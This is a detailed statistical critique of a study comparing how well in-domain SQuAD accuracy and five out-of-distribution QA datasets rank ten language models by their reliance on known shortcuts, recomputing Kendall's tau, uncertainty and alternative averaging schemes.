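*Signal and Noise* (2025) points out that Kendall's tau is a rescaling of the share of pairs that both rankings order the same way. A tau of 0.70 means that the rankings agree on 85% of pairs, and a tau of zero means that they agree on half, the share expected by chance.

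Several of these rankings contain ties, which need a correction. The usual version, called tau-b, is the default in SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing:

τ_b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)).

Here T is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking, and U is the number tied only in the second. The formula excludes pairs tied in both rankings.

In the comparison of SQuAD accuracy with shortcut reliance, ELECTRA-L and DeBERTa3-L tie on SQuAD, and T5-L and DeBERTa3-L tie on reliance. That leaves 43 pairs. The two rankings disagree on six of them:

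- RoBERTa-L relies less on shortcuts than DeBERTa3-L but scores lower on SQuAD.
- T5-L relies less on shortcuts than RoBERTa-Dist but scores lower.
- XLM-R-L relies less on shortcuts than RoBERTa-B, RoBERTa-Dist and RoBERTa-B (ours), but scores lower than all three.
- RoBERTa-B relies less on shortcuts than RoBERTa-Dist but scores lower.

The other 37 pairs agree, so

τ_b = (37 − 6) / √(44 × 44) = 31 / 44 = 0.70.

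NaturalQuestions has no tied scores, so only the tie between T5-L and DeBERTa3-L on reliance remains. Of the other 44 pairs, 24 agree and 20 disagree:

τ_b = (24 − 20) / √(44 × 45) = 4 / 44.5 = 0.09.

The model with the higher NaturalQuestions score relied less on shortcuts in 24 of 44 pairs, hardly more often than expected by chance. The model with the higher SQuAD accuracy did so in 37 of 43 pairs.

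| Ranking by | Pairs that agree | Pairs that disagree | Tied pairs | Tau with shortcut reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 40 | 4 | 1 | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 39 | 5 | 1 | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 38 | 5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (in-domain) | 37 | 6 | 2 | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 27 | 16 | 2 | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 24 | 20 | 1 | 0.09 |

The paper's central result is that three of the OOD datasets give model rankings slightly closer to the ranking by shortcut reliance than SQuAD's validation set does, and two give rankings much further from it than SQuAD's does.

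All six tau values calculated here from the published ranks match the paper's chart of correlations. A summary table in the same paper gives different values for TriviaQA (0.87) and AdversarialQA (0.78), although its caption describes the figures as identical to the chart's. Both are possible values of tau for ten models with no ties (42 pairs of models ranked the same way and 3 the opposite way for TriviaQA, 40 and 5 for AdversarialQA), so they may be left over from an earlier version of the analysis. The order of the datasets is the same with either set of values.

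### Large models against small ones

All five large networks rank ahead of all five base-sized ones on shortcut reliance. (RoBERTa-Dist is base-sized, whichever of the two candidate networks it is.) Of the 45 pairs, 25 compare a large network with a base-sized one, so a dataset can reach a high tau mainly by separating the two groups. The next table shows how many untied pairs agree within and between the groups.

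| Ranking by | Large against base-sized | Among the large models | Among the base-sized models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 25 of 25 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 10 |
| AdversarialQA | 25 of 25 | 5 of 9 | 9 of 10 |
| NewsQA | 24 of 24 | 6 of 9 | 8 of 10 |
| SQuAD | 21 of 25 | 7 of 8 | 9 of 10 |
| SearchQA | 17 of 25 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| NaturalQuestions | 9 of 25 | 7 of 9 | 8 of 10 |

NaturalQuestions orders the models within each group about as well as the other datasets do. Its tau is low because it ranks three large models, RoBERTa-L, DeBERTa3-L and XLM-R-L, seventh, eighth and tenth, behind most of the small models. SearchQA does poorly in all three columns.

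The high values are also less impressive because ranking the models by size alone, without running any tests, would give a tau of 0.75, the same as for NewsQA and higher than for SQuAD. In that ranking, the five large models would tie for first place and the five small ones would tie behind them. All 25 pairs of a large and a small model would agree with the ranking it is compared with. Of the 20 pairs within the groups, 19 would be tied only in the size ranking, and one, T5-L and DeBERTa3-L, would be tied in both. Tau would therefore be 25 / √(44 × 25) = 0.75.

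Among the five large models, which an evaluator would most want to tell apart, the AdversarialQA ranking agrees with the ranking by shortcut reliance on 5 of 9 pairs, and the TriviaQA ranking agrees on 6 of 9. The SQuAD ranking agrees most often, on 7 of 8 pairs, but these counts are too small to establish much.

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, which compared more than 40 language-model benchmarks. The rankings from two benchmarks usually agree better over models of mixed quality than over models next to each other in rank. They recommend reporting agreement at several levels, for instance over groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models, because someone choosing among the best few cares little whether a benchmark can identify the weak ones.

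### Picking the best model

Kendall's tau gives a pair of models at the bottom of the ranking as much weight as a pair at the top, so it can be a poor guide for an evaluator who needs only the best one.

| Ranking by | Top model | Average relative drop | Excess over ELECTRA-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | ELECTRA-L and DeBERTa3-L, tied | 3.61% and 4.07% | 0 or 13% |
| TriviaQA | DeBERTa3-L | 4.07% | 13% |
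| AdversarialQA | DeBERTa3-L | 4.07% | 13% |
| NewsQA | T5-L | 4.65% | 29% |
| SearchQA | ELECTRA-L | 3.61% | 0 |
| NaturalQuestions | T5-L | 4.65% | 29% |

SearchQA, with a tau of 0.25, is the only OOD dataset on which the model that relies least on shortcuts comes first. On NewsQA, with a tau of 0.75, the same model comes first as on NaturalQuestions, and it relies more on shortcuts than either of the two models tied for first on SQuAD. Those two each scored 89.25% on SQuAD's 10,570 validation questions, which corresponds to 9,434 correct answers.

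SearchQA's success depends on ELECTRA-L being among the ten models. Without it, the top model on SearchQA would be XLM-R-L, which has an average drop of 4.83%, the highest of the remaining large models. The top model on each of SQuAD, TriviaQA and AdversarialQA would be DeBERTa3-L, which has an average drop of 4.07%.

Štefánik and colleagues write that the most robust model on three of the five OOD datasets differs from the one in the shortcut ranking, but the ranks in their tables show a difference on four, all except SearchQA. The count would be three if they treated TriviaQA as a tie, since DeBERTa3-L leads ELECTRA-L there by only 0.08 points.

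They also write that choosing a model by its performance on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions may give one with 23% more average dependence on shortcuts. But T5-L's average drop of 4.65% is 29% larger than ELECTRA-L's 3.61%. The printed number is closer to 22%, which is how much smaller ELECTRA-L's drop is than T5-L's, but that is a different comparison.

Two smaller errors could also mislead a reader looking for the best model. The text calls RoBERTa-L the model least reliant on shortcuts, but this is true only among the five models the researchers trained themselves. According to the appendix, the table of scores lists models by average reliance, but the rows follow average OOD rank, so T5-L appears second.

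T5-L may not be such a bad choice, either. It has the smallest drop of any model on distance to the question's words, the shortcut with the clearest evidence. Answer length accounts for about three quarters of its excess over ELECTRA-L, with T5-L dropping 15.0% and ELECTRA-L 11.0%. Mikula and colleagues had earlier measured a larger gap on answer length for human annotators than for any model. If an evaluator cared only about the distance shortcut, only two of the six datasets, NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, would have led to the right model.

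### The average over test datasets

The paper also reports an average OOD ranking, which has a tau of 0.76 with shortcut reliance. This ranking includes SQuAD, as do the paper's average scores. The sums below, calculated from the published ranks, show how the top five models compare when SQuAD is left out.

| Model | Sum of ranks on all six datasets | Position | Sum of ranks on the five OOD datasets | Position |
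|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-L | 15 | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| T5-L | 17 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| DeBERTa3-L | 22 | 3 | 21 | 3 |
| RoBERTa-Dist | 26 | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| RoBERTa-L | 27 | 5 | 24 | 5 |

The other five models keep their positions. The only change is that T5-L moves ahead of ELECTRA-L, which adds one disagreement. Now 38 pairs agree and 6 disagree, so tau falls from 0.76 to 0.72. The average of the purely OOD ranks therefore tracks shortcut reliance about as well as SQuAD accuracy alone, whose tau is 0.70, and it no longer ranks the least reliant model first.

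Averaging scores instead of ranks puts ELECTRA-L back on top, with a mean of 46.1% over the five OOD datasets compared with 44.2% for T5-L. Tau stays at 0.72. ELECTRA-L's lead comes entirely from SearchQA, where it scores 14.5 points higher than T5-L. T5-L is ahead by an average of 1.2 points on the other four datasets. The average score therefore puts the right model first only because it includes SearchQA, one of the two datasets whose rankings agree least with shortcut reliance.

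Štefánik and colleagues conclude that averaging over many OOD datasets need not assess robustness better than one well-chosen dataset. This is plausible because adding a dataset that measures something else can only dilute a good one. However, TriviaQA outperforms their average by only one pair of models, with 40 agreements against 39. Averaging the ranks on just the three better datasets, TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA, gives a tau of 0.77, which is no improvement on TriviaQA alone.

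Perlitz and colleagues recommend combining several benchmarks into one reference ranking, but only benchmarks that suit the purpose of the comparison. In their data, combining benchmarks reduced the variation in agreement scores by about 30%. Here, it is unclear whether SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are suitable for detecting shortcuts.

### The average over shortcuts

The reliance ranking that serves as the standard is itself an average, and it depends on how the researchers combined these relative drops:

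| Model | Distance | Entity match | Keyword match | Shared words | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-L | 4.96% | 1.47% | 0.21% | 0.41% | 10.98% |
| RoBERTa-L | 5.11% | 1.27% | 0.99% | 0.21% | 12.08% |
| T5-L | 4.13% | 1.81% | 1.94% | 0.35% | 15.02% |
| DeBERTa3-L | 4.60% | 2.16% | 1.12% | 1.05% | 11.40% |
| XLM-R-L | 7.97% | 2.36% | 3.61% | 0.06% | 10.17% |
| RoBERTa-B | 7.39% | 1.07% | 2.39% | 0.80% | 12.16% |
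| RoBERTa-Dist | 6.89% | 2.17% | 2.24% | 0.72% | 12.97% |
| RoBERTa-B (ours) | 7.74% | 2.64% | 2.12% | 0.43% | 12.52% |
| ELECTRA-B | 8.23% | 2.44% | 2.45% | 1.11% | 11.72% |
| BERT-B | 11.57% | 3.70% | 2.15% | 1.53% | 16.81% |

Averaging ranks gives every shortcut the same weight, however little the models differ on it. XLM-R-L (0.06%) and T5-L (0.35%) are two places apart on shared words, but models with much larger differences on distance are also two places apart. XLM-R-L ranks fifth overall because it comes first on shared words and answer length, the two shortcuts with the least evidence that models rely on them more than people do. It comes eighth on distance, seventh on entity match and tenth on keyword match.

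Averaging the drops themselves has the opposite weakness, because answer length outweighs everything else. It also puts RoBERTa-B just ahead of XLM-R-L, so the large models no longer take all the top places.

Neither method is clearly right, so the columns below show whether the result depends on the method. The first and last columns are the paper's own values. The middle two are calculated from the same published numbers. One averages the drops directly, and the other averages ranks over the four shortcuts other than answer length.

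| Ranking by | Average rank, five shortcuts | Average drop, five shortcuts | Average rank without answer length | Distance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

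SearchQA and NaturalQuestions rank far below the other datasets by every standard, but the order of the other four is much less stable. SQuAD is fourth with the paper's method, second when the drops are averaged directly, and tied with NewsQA for first when answer length is left out. So the paper's claim that some OOD datasets match shortcut reliance "much better" than in-domain accuracy holds only for one way of averaging.

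No dataset's ranking of the models agrees well with the ranking based on answer length alone. The highest tau is 0.29, for TriviaQA. NaturalQuestions has a tau of −0.47, so models that score high on it tend to lose more accuracy on long answers. This partly explains the low overall tau for NaturalQuestions, but it is not the main reason, since the tau is still only 0.18 when answer length is left out.

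### Uncertainty from having only ten models

Two unrelated rankings of ten models will often partly agree by chance. SciPy's documentation gives the approximate variance of Kendall's tau for unrelated rankings of n items without ties as 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)). For n = 10, the variance is 0.062 and the standard deviation is 0.25. With ten items, tau must reach 0.511 to differ significantly from zero at the two-sided 5% level, and 0.644 at the 1% level, according to the exact critical values in the University of York's *Upper Critical Values for Kendall’s Rank Correlation Coefficient τ̂*.

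TriviaQA, AdversarialQA, NewsQA and SQuAD all pass the stricter threshold. SearchQA (0.25) and NaturalQuestions (0.09) pass neither, but these results don't settle whether the two datasets are related to shortcut reliance, because a moderate relationship could easily produce such values with ten models. The thresholds assume no ties, and SciPy recommends a permutation test for small samples with ties, but one or two tied pairs should make little difference here.

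The difference between TriviaQA's tau of 0.81 and SQuAD's 0.70 is equivalent to reversing two pairs of models and breaking one tie, and the choice of score could account for almost all of it. Štefánik and colleagues checked their own five models with F1 instead of exact match and found the same ranking on most OOD datasets, with at most two swaps on the others. Two swaps among ten models can change tau by 0.09.

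No single model is responsible for the poor results of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions. Leaving out each model in turn and recalculating gives a tau of 0.06 to 0.37 for SearchQA and −0.08 to 0.20 for NaturalQuestions, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for SQuAD. TriviaQA's range, 0.76 to 0.89, overlaps with SQuAD's.

Leaving out one model at a time can't show how the results would change with ten different models. Perlitz and colleagues drew random sets of models and found that the tau between two benchmarks had a standard deviation of up to 0.25 when the sets were small. They recommend using at least ten models, preferably more, drawn at random from a wide range. The SQuAD comparison has ten models, the minimum, but they are not a random sample.

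### Uncertainty from the test questions

Each score also depends on which questions are in the test. Judging by the published scores, the researchers seem to have used 2,000 questions each from NewsQA and SearchQA, but the available sets are larger. TensorFlow lists 16,980 validation questions for SearchQA, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for NewsQA* lists 5,166. If the researchers' copies were of similar size, scoring all the questions would have cut the standard error from about 1.1 points to 0.7 on NewsQA, and from about 1 point to 0.3 on SearchQA.

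The top three models on NewsQA are T5-L (47.45%), RoBERTa-L (46.90%) and ELECTRA-L (46.85%). Scores on the same questions should be compared in pairs, because a hard set of questions lowers both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that for many language-model tests, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. By this rule, T5-L's lead of 0.6 points over ELECTRA-L is about half a standard error.

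Wang's rule comes from models that may give a different answer each time, whereas span-marking models always give the same one, so the error could be smaller here. Counting correct answers directly avoids this problem. Out of 2,000 questions, T5-L answered 949 correctly and ELECTRA-L 937. Let m be the number of questions that only one of them got right. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour either model, and the lead would have a standard deviation of √m. A lead of 12 is significant at the 5% level only if 12 / √m is at least 1.96, which requires m to be no more than 37. Because these are two different networks that each failed on more than half of the questions, m is almost certainly far higher than 37, and the lead is therefore not significant.

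NewsQA therefore gives no real evidence that T5-L is better than ELECTRA-L, and the 29% excess in the table of top picks depends on a lead that another sample of questions could easily reverse. Another sample could also easily swap second and third place on AdversarialQA. NLP-progress' *Question answering* lists 1,000 validation questions for each of that dataset's three parts, and all ten published scores fit a total of 3,000. With that total, T5-L's 37.93% and ELECTRA-L's 37.90% differ by a single question. ELECTRA-L's lead on SearchQA is much less likely to reverse, at 8.9 points or 178 questions.

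Publishing ranks alone hides such differences. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) notes that leaderboards often give single ranks without any measure of uncertainty. Several methods can give each rank a confidence interval, and *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) explains that such intervals contain all the models' true ranks at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. On NewsQA, the intervals for T5-L, RoBERTa-L and ELECTRA-L would almost certainly each include all of the first three places. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the simpler remedy of publishing the difference between each pair of models with its standard error.

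Near-ties among the models also affect tau. NewsQA ranks its top three models in the reverse of their order by shortcut reliance. If a new sample of questions reversed those three, NewsQA's tau would rise from 0.75 to 0.89, the highest of all the datasets. The published scores are therefore not enough to determine which of TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA is the best guide to shortcut reliance.

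SearchQA and NaturalQuestions also have near-ties, but their tau values stay low however the near-tied models are ordered. On SearchQA, the four models in sixth to ninth place are within 0.85 points of one another, and the order that maximises tau raises it from 0.25 to 0.40. On NaturalQuestions, RoBERTa-B (ours), RoBERTa-B and ELECTRA-L are within 0.64 points, and their best order raises tau from 0.09 to 0.22.

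## Whether the comparison is fair to the out-of-distribution tests

Štefánik and colleagues found that accuracy on SearchQA and NaturalQuestions is a much worse indicator of reliance on shortcuts than ordinary accuracy on SQuAD. But they measured shortcut reliance on the SQuAD validation set, the same 10,570 questions that give each model its in-domain score, and they don't discuss whether this favours SQuAD. The result also depends on which shortcuts they counted, and a test dataset may expose weaknesses that none of those shortcuts covers. They acknowledge only this last problem.

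### One set of questions for both measurements

The overlap is easiest to see with the distance shortcut. In 15.6% of the validation questions, the answer is more than seven words from the nearest question word. Let w be this share, N a model's accuracy on the near questions and F its accuracy on the far ones. Its SQuAD accuracy A and its relative drop D are then

A = (1 − w)N + wF and D = (N − F) / N,

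and combining them gives

A = N(1 − wD).

If two models do equally well on the near questions, the one with the smaller drop must have the higher SQuAD accuracy. Two invented models show what happens when both accuracies change. (D is the plain drop here, without the bootstrapped margins.)

| Invented model | Near questions | Far questions | SQuAD accuracy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 90% | 82% | 88.8% | 8.9% |
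| Weaker | 87% | 76% | 85.3% | 12.6% |

The stronger model makes about a quarter fewer errors on both kinds of question, with 10 instead of 13 per hundred on near questions and 18 instead of 24 on far questions. Its accuracy drops by 8 points from near to far questions, compared with 11 for the weaker model, even though it has not improved at far questions in particular. The drop is smaller because accuracy on near questions is already close to its ceiling, so removing about a quarter of the errors adds only three points on near questions but six on far questions.

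The two measures don't have to agree. If the weaker model improved to 90% on the near questions and stayed at 76% on the far ones, its SQuAD accuracy would rise to 87.8%, but its drop would also rise, to 15.6%. Whether the measures agree in practice depends on which pattern the real models follow.

Štefánik and colleagues don't publish accuracy on the two segments, but their figures are enough to estimate it. The estimates below are the two accuracies that reproduce both the published drop and the model's SQuAD score, assuming that the drop is the bootstrapped gap divided by accuracy on the near questions.

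| Model | Near questions | Far questions | Far error rate / near error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-L | 90.7% | 81.5% | 1.99 |
| DeBERTa3-L | 90.6% | 81.8% | 1.95 |
| RoBERTa-L | 89.4% | 79.9% | 1.89 |
| RoBERTa-Dist | 87.9% | 76.7% | 1.93 |
| T5-L | 87.5% | 78.7% | 1.70 |
| RoBERTa-B | 87.1% | 75.3% | 1.91 |
| RoBERTa-B (ours) | 86.7% | 74.6% | 1.91 |
| XLM-R-L | 86.6% | 74.3% | 1.92 |
| ELECTRA-B | 86.1% | 73.6% | 1.90 |
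| BERT-B | 83.4% | 68.0% | 1.93 |

Nine of the ten models make 1.9 to 2.0 times as many errors on far questions as on near ones, whether they are strong or weak. BERT-B's published drop on distance is more than twice ELECTRA-L's, but this seems to be almost entirely because BERT-B makes more errors of every kind. Mikula and colleagues trained five of the same networks separately and published their far-question accuracies. These accuracies are two to three points higher than the estimates, perhaps because they mark the upper end of the confidence interval, but they rank the networks in the same order.

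The relative drop is still a reasonable measure of how much accuracy a model will lose on far questions, for someone who expects many of them. It is a poor way to compare how much models of different strength depend on distance. SQuAD accuracy agrees well with the drop on distance (tau = 0.81) largely because both reflect how many errors a model makes overall.

T5-L is the one exception. It has the lowest error ratio and ranks first on NewsQA and NaturalQuestions but only fifth on SQuAD. For this shortcut, results on those two OOD datasets may reflect a real strength that the in-domain ranking does not. But this is only one model, and the standard error of its ratio is roughly 0.1.

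Using the same questions twice also lets luck affect both measures. The standard error on the 1,651 far questions is about 16 correct answers. A model that happens to get 16 more of them right gains 0.15 points of SQuAD accuracy, and its drop shrinks by about 1.1 points, so both measures improve together. This effect is probably small. Apart from the tie at the top, only two pairs of models are within 0.15 points on SQuAD: RoBERTa-Dist and T5-L, and RoBERTa-B (ours) and XLM-R-L. In both pairs the model with the higher SQuAD score relies more on shortcuts, so luck in ordering those pairs has not made the SQuAD ranking look better.

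Using the same questions doesn't guarantee agreement on the other shortcuts either. SQuAD accuracy's tau with the drop is 0.58 for keyword match and 0.49 for entity match, but only 0.27 for answer length and 0.22 for shared words.

### What the shared questions cannot explain

None of the OOD datasets contains SQuAD's validation questions, yet TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA agree with the reliance ranking at least as well as SQuAD does. The absence of those questions therefore can't explain why SearchQA and NaturalQuestions agree with the ranking less than these three do. Their low agreement needs another explanation even if the comparison with SQuAD is disregarded.

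AdversarialQA is slightly less independent of SQuAD than the other two, because Bartolo and colleagues took its validation passages from SQuAD's validation set.

An OOD dataset can also benefit from the arithmetic indirectly. TriviaQA ranks the ten models in much the same order as SQuAD, with a tau of 0.76 between them. If SQuAD accuracy agrees with the reliance ranking because stronger models have smaller drops, TriviaQA will agree with it for the same reason. A partial tau estimates how much agreement between rankings x and y remains after allowing for a third ranking z:

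τ(x, y | z) = (τ_xy − τ_xz τ_yz) / √((1 − τ_xz²)(1 − τ_yz²)).

For TriviaQA and shortcut reliance, allowing for SQuAD accuracy, this is

(0.81 − 0.76 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.76²)(1 − 0.70²)) = 0.59

with the unrounded values. The same calculation gives 0.52 for AdversarialQA and 0.60 for NewsQA. By the paper's own standard, then, all three contain some information about shortcut reliance that SQuAD accuracy lacks.

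### Counting different shortcuts

That standard includes answer length, on which human annotators had a larger gap than any of the five models that Mikula and colleagues fine-tuned on SQuAD. Without answer length, the sums of the ranks on the other four shortcuts put the models in this order:

| Model | Sum of four ranks | Position without answer length | Position in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
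| RoBERTa-L | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| ELECTRA-L | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| T5-L | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| DeBERTa3-L | 18 | 4 | 3 |
| RoBERTa-B | 22 | 5 | 6 |
| RoBERTa-Dist | 24 | 6 | 7 |
| XLM-R-L | 26 | 7 | 5 |
| RoBERTa-B (ours) | 26 | 7 | 8 |
| ELECTRA-B | 35 | 9 | 9 |
| BERT-B | 36 | 10 | 10 |

These changes are small, but they reverse the order of TriviaQA and SQuAD. XLM-R-L, which is fifth on TriviaQA and eighth on SQuAD, falls to a tie for seventh. DeBERTa3-L, which is first on TriviaQA, is now alone in fourth.

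A stricter standard would also drop shared words and keep only distance, keyword match and entity match, the three shortcuts on which all five of those models had larger gaps than people did. The next table gives both results, calculated from the published ranks.

| Ranking by | Pairs that agree / disagree, without answer length | Tau | Pairs that agree / disagree, three shortcuts | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
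| SQuAD | 38 / 5 | 0.75 | 39 / 4 | 0.80 |
| NewsQA | 38 / 5 | 0.75 | 36 / 7 | 0.66 |
| TriviaQA | 36 / 8 | 0.63 | 36 / 8 | 0.63 |
| AdversarialQA | 35 / 9 | 0.58 | 35 / 9 | 0.58 |
| NaturalQuestions | 26 / 18 | 0.18 | 27 / 17 | 0.22 |
| SearchQA | 24 / 19 | 0.11 | 25 / 18 | 0.16 |

SQuAD ranks first when only the three best-supported shortcuts are counted, so the advantage of some OOD datasets in the paper depends on the shortcuts with the weakest evidence. But the shared questions and the error arithmetic would also put SQuAD first, so its lead doesn't show that in-domain testing is better at detecting shortcuts.

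TriviaQA also loses most of its independent information. Without answer length, its partial tau falls from 0.59 to 0.13, and AdversarialQA's falls from 0.52 to 0.10. NewsQA's stays at 0.60, and is still 0.42 with only three shortcuts. NewsQA is therefore the most promising OOD supplement to SQuAD, although its top three models are too close together for their order to mean much.

SearchQA and NaturalQuestions stay weak even with only three shortcuts.

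### Weaknesses outside the five shortcuts

A low tau means that a dataset's ranking differs from the ranking by these shortcuts. The dataset could still be useful, since the models may be failing on it for other reasons that matter to users, such as unfamiliar vocabulary or long passages.

Štefánik and colleagues call the narrow range of shortcuts the main limitation of their work. They write that known shortcuts are "only a small subset of functional failures" and would like future evaluations to cover other kinds. Question answering was still the best-documented task they could find. They knew of only three shortcuts for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and one for in-context learning.

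All five measurements behind the reliance ranking use SQuAD's short Wikipedia paragraphs, so they can't detect a model that loses track of the question in a long news article. An evaluator whose documents are long, messy web pages might therefore reasonably prefer the SearchQA ranking.

Miller and colleagues found a weakness of this kind with their questions about Reddit posts, where the models lost an average of 14.0 F1 points, while human readers lost only 2.9. Some of that loss may come from the known shortcuts, but a measurement on Wikipedia paragraphs couldn't show whether it does.

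High agreement needs the same caution. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular OOD benchmarks lack the shifts in spurious correlations that would harm a model. On such benchmarks, higher in-domain accuracy brings higher OOD accuracy. TriviaQA and AdversarialQA fit this description better than the other OOD datasets in the study, since SQuAD scores account for more than 80% of the variation in their scores. Their model rankings may agree with the reliance ranking because both datasets measure general ability, which also shrinks the drops.

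### A fairer test

The simplest improvement would be to measure shortcut reliance on questions that don't count toward the in-domain score. Miller and colleagues' new Wikipedia set is suitable. It has 7,938 questions on 48 articles that are in neither SQuAD's training set nor its validation set. If far questions are as common there as in SQuAD, it contains about 1,240 of them, enough for bootstrap samples of 800. At the same rate, the *New York Times* set would have nearly 1,600. Crowdworkers gave at least two additional answers to each question, so an evaluator could also calculate a human gap for every shortcut.

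Fresh questions would remove the shared luck, but stronger models would still have smaller drops. To correct for that, an evaluator could fit a trend that predicts far accuracy from near accuracy across many models, then rank each model by how far above or below the trend it falls. This applies the idea of effective robustness to the two segments. An OOD dataset would pass this test if the models that beat their predicted score on it also beat their predicted accuracy on far questions.

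Far questions may also simply be harder, and editing the passages would deal with that problem. Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023), in *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, had GPT-4 edit 300 passages from SQuAD and 300 from NewsQA to trigger known shortcuts. One type of edit inserted words between the answer and the nearest question word, leaving both unchanged, and added 13 tokens on average. The researchers then checked by hand that the original answer was still correct, and kept 490 of the 600 passages. They counted a model as misled only if it answered correctly before the edit and wrongly afterwards.

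Levy and colleagues also ran a control on the SQuAD passages, in which GPT-4 extended the text and rephrased the sentence containing the answer without any instructions about shortcuts. When GPT-4 answered the questions, its F1 was 87.4% on the original passages, 79.2% after the control edits and 69.8% after the shortcut edits. Almost half of the 17.6-point loss therefore came from editing of any kind. The other 9.4 points do not measure the effect of shortcuts alone, because the researchers generated several versions of most edits and kept those that best misled GPT-3.5.

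For ranking models, it would be better to make one edit at a time and choose it without consulting any model, since using a model to choose could put some model families at a disadvantage. Each passage would also need a control edit that adds the same number of words elsewhere. A model's reliance on distance would then be the share of its correct answers it loses when the added words separate the answer from the question word, minus the share it loses with the control edit.

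A fairer test would also need more models, all trained on the same version of SQuAD. With forty models instead of ten, the standard deviation of tau between unrelated rankings would fall from 0.25 to 0.11. Each network's scores should be averaged over several training runs with different random seeds before ranking, because runs of the same network, such as BERT, can't be counted as independent models.

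Zhou and colleagues trained BERT and XLNet on SQuAD ten times each with different seeds, then tested them on Jia and Liang's passages with added distractor sentences. After adjusting for the size of the test sets, BERT's F1 varied 2.6 times as much between runs on the AddSent version as on SQuAD's own validation set, and XLNet's varied 1.8 times as much. Scores on segments of an ordinary validation set may vary less, since models in the same study were highly stable on SNLI-hard, a subset of a standard validation set for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Tests on edited passages would probably need more training runs than tests on segments.

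The measured reliance ranking contains errors, which limit how well any test dataset can agree with it. *BenchBrowser* (2026) estimates this kind of limit by drawing two independent samples from the same set of questions, ranking the models on each and calculating tau between the two rankings. If two such samples gave reliance rankings with a tau of only 0.8, a test dataset that reached 0.75 would be close to the limit.

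## Why a dataset can reward reliance on shortcuts

Even with perfect measurements, a model that relies on a shortcut can rank above one that doesn't when the shortcut works on enough of the test dataset's questions.

### How often the shortcut has to work

Suppose a robust model scores 80% whether or not a shortcut applies. Another model relies on the shortcut and scores 95% where it works and 40% where it fails. If the shortcut works on a share s of the questions, the shortcut model's score is

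95s + 40(1 − s) = 40 + 55s,

which is above 80 when s is more than 40/55, or about 73%.

| Questions on which the shortcut works | Robust model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 67.5% |
| 70% | 80% | 78.5% |
| 75% | 80% | 81.3% |
| 84% | 80% | 86.2% |
| 95% | 80% | 92.3% |

In SQuAD's validation set, 84% of the answers are within seven words of a question word. If a model relies on this closeness as a shortcut and fails on the other 16%, it still scores six points higher than the robust model. The robust model would score higher only on a dataset where more than 27% of the answers are farther away than that. A dataset with 25% would be much harder for the shortcut model than SQuAD is, but the shortcut model would still score higher.

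In general, suppose the robust model scores R everywhere, and the shortcut model scores W where the shortcut works and F where it fails. The shortcut model scores higher overall when the share of questions on which the shortcut works exceeds (R − F) / (W − F). This threshold rises with R, and is 82% when R is 85%.

Real models differ much less than these two. The closest case among the ten in the SQuAD comparison is RoBERTa-Dist and T5-L. By the estimates of near and far accuracy worked out earlier, RoBERTa-Dist is about half a point better on near questions and two points worse on far ones, which gives a threshold of about 81%. SQuAD is just above that, and RoBERTa-Dist does lead there, by 0.08 points. On a dataset with fewer near questions T5-L should lead. (Half a point is well within sampling error, so this shows the mechanism and proves little about the two models.)

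In 43 of the 45 pairs, though, the same model scores higher on both near and far questions, so no mixture of the two can reverse the order. The distance shortcut therefore can't have changed the rankings of these ten models much on any dataset. It is a bigger risk when comparing models trained in different ways, such as an ordinary model and one trained to avoid shortcuts.

### Models trained on the test datasets

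Training a model on another dataset can show whether that dataset shares SQuAD's shortcuts. Mikula and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large separately on four datasets, then measured each model's gaps on the same segments of the SQuAD validation set. The table gives the gaps in exact-match points.

| Shortcut | Trained on SQuAD | On AdversarialQA | On NaturalQuestions | On TriviaQA | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
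| Answer length | 10.9 | 12.4 | 8.2 | 43.2 | 13.6 |
| Distance | 4.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Keyword match | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Entity match | 0.9 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Shared words | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Subject position | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Answer position | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 2.2 |

The distance row is the best evidence that datasets share shortcuts. The question writers for NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA hadn't seen the passages, but models trained on their questions do clearly worse when the answer is far from the question's words, while human annotators do hardly any worse.

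Štefánik and colleagues report the same kind of experiment with NewsQA and SearchQA added, as an average relative drop.

| Training dataset | Average relative drop on SQuAD's validation set |
|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 3.09% |
| SQuAD | 3.17% |
| NaturalQuestions | 3.22% |
| TriviaQA | 15.28% |
| SearchQA | 16.21% |

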